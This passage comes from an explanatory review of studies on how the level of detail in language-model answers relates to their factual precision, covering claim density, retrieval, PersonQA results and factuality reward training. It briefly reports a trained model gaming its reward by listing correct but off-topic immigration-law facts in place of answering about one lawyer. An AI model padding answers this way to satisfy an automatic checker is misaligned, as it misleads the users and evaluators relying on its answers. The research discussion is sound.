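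After training, answers from the three Qwen3 models were also 56 to 63 per cent shorter. Some of the gain in precision may therefore come from the answers being shorter, as the experiments with longer biographies suggest, although GPT-4o lost only a little precision as its answers got longer.

In a further experiment, Luo and colleagues tested the link between the model's confidence and how much it writes more directly, by changing some of the labels in its reasoning before it wrote its answer. Marking unreliable steps as reliable made answers longer, and marking reliable steps as unreliable made them shorter. In this respect, training made the models more like the careful speaker, whose detail is a sign of knowledge. But the researchers measured the length of the answers, which is a poor guide to specificity, so it's unclear whether the models also became less exact about the doubtful claims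 they kept.

Training improved scores much less than giving the model retrieved documents did. On biographies, retrieval raised the untrained Qwen3 14B's score from 43.5 to 87.6, and training raised it further to only 89.9.

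## When more detailed answers are also more accurate

The gain Luo and colleagues got from retrieved documents suggests how an answer could be both more detailed and more accurate than another. A model given the right document can copy an exact date that another model would have to guess or leave out. Several comparisons show more detail alongside higher precision, and they are the best evidence against the idea that detail predicts error. However, most of them compare different models or different sources of information.

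### Facts per 100 words in three systems

The averages that Min and colleagues report for their three systems give these densities.

| System | Facts | Words | Facts per 100 words | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 110.6 | 23.8 | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 154.5 | 22.5 | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI | 40.8 | 151.0 | 27.0 | 71.5% |

PerplexityAI had the highest density of facts and the highest precision, but ChatGPT had the lowest density and came second in precision. Three systems are too few to show a trend. Some of PerplexityAI's density came from irrelevant material in its search results. Without the facts checkers marked irrelevant, it gave about 22.6 facts per 100 words, compared with 20.4 for InstructGPT and 20.3 for ChatGPT.

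The total number of facts is a poor guide to a system's precision too. Min and colleagues used their scoring program to check biographies that twelve models wrote of 500 other people. StableLM, MPT Chat and ChatGPT all averaged 37 or 38 facts per biography, but precision was 17 per cent for StableLM, 30 per cent for MPT Chat and much higher for ChatGPT. GPT-4 was about as accurate as ChatGPT, although it averaged 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT averaged 37. Vicuna 7B and Alpaca 7B, two open models of the same size, averaged 46 and 17 facts respectively, but both had a precision of about 40 per cent.

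### Why system averages can mislead

Like the averages for models A and B in the first section, these figures can't show whether a system's denser biographies are more or less accurate than its sparser ones. Across all the answers from several systems, the relation between density and precision has two parts:

covariance over all answers = average covariance within systems + covariance between the systems' averages

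Covariance is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The table gives only the last part. If each extra fact per 100 words lowered the precision of a PerplexityAI biography by 1 percentage point, the table could still show the same averages of 27.0 facts and 71.5 per cent.

PerplexityAI's search engine could also have made its answers both denser and more precise without either change affecting the other. The comparison can help someone choose a system, but not decide which parts of a PerplexityAI biography to trust.

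Citations didn't help with that decision either. PerplexityAI attached them to 36.0 per cent of its supported sentences and 37.6 per cent of its unsupported ones. The likelihood ratio is about 0.96, so a citation provided almost no evidence that a sentence was right.

### Legal answers from retrieved documents

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested retrieval more directly. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. The researchers combined four models with two search methods. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, while E5 compares numerical representations of the meaning of the question and the passages.

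The eight systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. The table shows the average number of claims per answer, followed by the average share of claims that the evidence didn't support.

| Model | GDPR, BM25 | GDPR, E5 | Civil code, BM25 | Civil code, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6; 4.6% | 9.2; 9.5% | 6.1; 17.9% | 5.7; 11.2% |
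| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.1; 3.4% | 6.0; 4.7% | 6.4; 16.4% | 4.0; 4.7% |
| GPT-4 | 13.5; 2.9% | 6.9; 3.0% | 6.9; 4.1% | 4.3; 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 17.9; 1.5% | 9.5; 5.6% | 7.5; 1.2% | 6.2; 4.9% |

GPT-5 with BM25 made the most claims about both laws and had the lowest error rate. Das and colleagues conclude that longer answers alone can't explain the open models' higher error rates. Across all eight systems, though, the number of claims correlates only weakly with the error rate. The correlation is −0.46 for the GDPR and 0.07 for the civil code, and with only eight systems, neither is clearly different from zero.

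Comparing the two search methods is more informative, because the model and the questions stay the same. On the GDPR, all four models made more claims with BM25 than with E5, and a smaller share of those claims was unsupported. GPT-5 made 51 unsupported claims in its 149 answers with BM25. With E5 it made 97, even though its answers contained only about half as many claims.

On the civil code, all four models again made more claims with BM25, but three of them had a higher error rate. More detail therefore went with higher precision on the GDPR but usually with lower precision on the civil code. The most likely explanation is that the passages BM25 found were more useful for the GDPR questions than for the civil code questions, where they may have prompted longer answers without supporting them.

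A further test, with 142 questions written by a legal expert, suggests that more detailed answers can also be less accurate. In all four combinations of search method and law, GPT-5 made more claims than GPT-4, and a larger share of its claims was unsupported. On the civil code with BM25, for example, GPT-5 averaged 4.9 claims, with 11.8 per cent unsupported, while GPT-4 averaged 2.7, with 3.1 per cent unsupported. Some of GPT-5's unsupported claims may have been true but drawn from its training rather than the evidence.

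Das and colleagues also report that the evidence contradicted a smaller share of GPT-5's claims than of GPT-4's. This result is hard to interpret because the published rates conflict with the paper's definitions. Contradicted claims are defined as a subset of unsupported ones, but for GPT-4 with BM25 on the expert's GDPR questions, the rates are 9.6 per cent contradicted and 5.8 per cent unsupported.

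### Longer answers that cover little more

A model that makes more claims may cover more of what a reader needs to know, or it may only add material that nobody can confirm. *Beyond Precision* compares the number of claims with both precision and recall for six models. It measures recall by extracting reference facts from retrieved documents and checking how many of them each answer includes.

On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims per reference fact, or about 60 per answer. GPT-4o mini made 5.2, or about 38 per answer. Gemini's recall was slightly higher, at 44.4 per cent compared with 42.6, but its precision was lower, at 28.6 per cent compared with 38.6. On these averages, Gemini made about 21 more claims per answer, but only about 2 more that the evidence supported.

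*Beyond Precision* finds this trade-off only in Gemini's overlong answers. Among the other five models, the two that made the most claims on LongFact were also the most precise, at 36.5 and 38.6 per cent. The other three scored between 34.4 and 35.9 per cent. Gemini's biographies had the highest precision and recall, though they were not unusually long compared with those of the other models.

The precision scores are much too low to take literally. They range from 6 to 14 per cent for the biographies, because a claim counts as correct only if the retrieved passages support it. GPT-4o mini scored 13.3 per cent on 183 people, while the larger GPT-4o scored more than 90 per cent on the same people with Zhao and colleagues' wider search. Some of Gemini's apparent loss of precision may therefore come from the search retrieving too little evidence.

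### More right answers and more wrong ones

A model can also have more factual knowledge than its predecessor and still be less reliable when it answers. OpenAI (2025) reports such a case in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, which describes the two models' safety tests. One test, PersonQA, consists of questions about people, based on publicly available facts.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Right, as a share of answers given |
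|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |

The last two columns assume that the published rates are shares of all questions, which is unclear from the card. If they are, o3 answered 29 more questions per 100 than the older o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. About 41 per cent of the net additional answers would then be correct.

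OpenAI says that o3 tends to make more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, and that the cause needs more research. The figures fit a model that has somewhat more knowledge but abstains much less often. They don't show how accurate o3's claims are in a long biography. The difference was smaller on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, where o3 was right 49 per cent of the time and wrong 51 per cent, compared with 47 and 44 per cent for o1.

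### Training for precision and detail together

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, don't all trade precision for detail in the same way. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared two of them with similar models that answer directly, using six sets of questions. QwQ 32B gave more supported claims per answer than Qwen 2.5 32B (27.3 compared with 21.9), but its precision was lower (38.3 per cent compared with 51.4). DeepSeek R1 gave fewer supported claims per answer than DeepSeek V3 (27.0 compared with 30.7), and its precision was also lower (44.7 per cent compared with 55.0).

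The researchers then tried to train a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to improve on both. For each training question, the model wrote four answers and a program scored them. The training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The score was:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that web search results support. The first term rewards precision. The second rewards supported detail, and the logarithm makes each additional claim add less. B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the one the original model wrote, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the weights λ and μ, and answers in the wrong format scored −1.

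The third term is there because a model can score well on the other two without answering the question. When asked about Leon Wildes in an early experiment, the model said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The table shows the averages for the original model and for versions trained with different rewards. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the new answer to the original model's.

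| Reward | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Precision and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| Precision, relevance and detail (λ = 0.01) | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| Precision, relevance and detail (λ = 0.1) | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

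Chen and colleagues chose the model in the third row as their main model and report a 23 per cent increase in detail, counting only supported claims. The average number of claims per answer, supported or not, fell from 45.6 to 39.8, so a reader who couldn't tell which claims had support would have seen slightly less detail than before.

The last two rows are stronger evidence that detail and precision can rise together. With the small detail reward, the model made the same number of claims as the original, but its precision was 22 points higher. With the larger reward, it made 61.2 claims, 34 per cent more than the original, and its precision was still 22 points higher.

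The larger reward also lowered precision only slightly compared with no detail reward. It added 15.2 supported claims and 6.2 unsupported ones, so about 71 per cent of the additional claims had support. Of all the main model's claims, about 73 per cent had support. The training questions were different from the test questions, so the model probably became better at choosing from what it had already learned.

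But GPT-4o preferred these longer answers less than half the time, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the trained model was again adding facts that were less relevant. General facts about immigration law are easier to get right than the details of one lawyer's career, so the training may have increased the number of claims partly by making them less specific to the subject. Answers also grew longer early in training, so the number of claims per answer may have risen without any increase in density.

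The scores come entirely from automatic checkers, and the researchers did no human validation. They used different checking models for training and testing, which reduces the risk that the trained model merely learned to satisfy one checker.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another training method, which targets density more directly. It combines a reward for factual accuracy with a penalty for excessive length or repetition, and is meant to encourage concise answers with a lot of information. The reward used by Chen and colleagues sets no limit on length.

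### Asking for a longer, structured answer

One experiment seems to show that asking for more text can sharply reduce errors without any change to the model. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) needed long answers to test a detector for false answers. They asked three models LongFact questions, first as written and then with a request for about 180 words covering three numbered aspects in four to five sentences each. A third version asked for about 750 words on ten aspects. The table shows the share of answers labelled as false. The last column comes from the published counts for the same set of questions.

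| Model | No length request | About 180 words | About 750 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 83.6% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.8% | 14.8% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base version) | 92.9% | 90.4% | 91.2% |

Error rates fell sharply for the first two models, which were trained to follow instructions. The base version of Llama, which lacked that training, mostly did not follow the request, and its error rate hardly changed.

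These rates don't measure factual precision, because GPT-5 mini gave each answer a single overall verdict. It had no reference answer or web search. When it judged an answer false, it checked again, and the researchers discarded the answer if the second verdict was favourable.

A simple calculation suggests that GPT-5 mini missed many small errors. At 20 claims per 100 words, a 750-word answer contains about 150 claims. If only 3.6 per cent of such answers contained any error, and errors were independent, about one claim in 4,000 would be false. When GPT-4o wrote 500 words on subjects other than people, about 3 per cent of its claims were unsupported. At that rate, about one 150-claim answer in a hundred would have no unsupported claims. Errors tend to cluster, so more answers than that would have none, but probably not as many as 96.4 per cent.

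GPT-5 mini's labels matched human labels on 95.3 per cent of answers from a different test, but Fujikawa and Sato say that this doesn't establish its accuracy on LongFact. They also suggest that the new request may have changed which claims the models made. Asking for several sentences on each aspect could encourage explanation in place of names and dates, and a judge may more readily accept a tidy, general answer. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence against the finding of Zhao and colleagues, who checked each claim separately, that precision falls as the requested length rises.

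### How to test density directly

None of the studies described so far relates detail density to precision across many answers by one model while holding both the subject and the length constant. Zhao and colleagues came closest when they compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words on two, but they varied how deeply the model covered each topic, not how tightly it packed its claims. A direct test could use a regression such as:

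precision = a + b × density + c × words + error

Each observation is one answer. The constant a differs by subject to account for the subject's fame and how much the source records about it. The coefficient b is the change in precision for each extra fact per 100 words when one model writes about the same subject at the same length. A negative b would mean that denser answers are less accurate, and a value near zero would mean that density does not help predict accuracy.

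The regression needs several answers about each subject. Bhardwaj and colleagues' collection roughly meets this requirement, with ten biographies of about 500 words for each of 183 people. Suppose precision typically varied by 5 points and density by 2 facts per 100 words among biographies of the same person. With 1,830 biographies, the standard error of b would be about 0.06 points, so even a small effect would be detectable.

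The way researchers split text into claims could create a false link between density and precision, because both are calculated from the number of claims. In the Earhart example, splitting an unchanged sentence more finely raised its precision, and would also raise its measured density. Researchers could avoid this by using one program to count claims for density and another to split the text for checking.

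Density may also vary for reasons that affect accuracy, such as topic. One biography might focus on a person's career and another on their childhood, and GPT-4o described childhoods less accurately than careers. To reduce this problem, researchers could specify the topics and randomly assign each request a target, such as 30 or 60 facts in 300 words. They would still need to check that the model followed the instructions.

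Even then, b would measure only how tightly the model packs its claims, and a model could reach a high target with vague claims. Researchers would also need to add the claims' average specificity to the regression, perhaps using Goren and colleagues' measure of how many people fit each claim. The results would then show separately how precision changes with the number of claims per 100 words and with their specificity.
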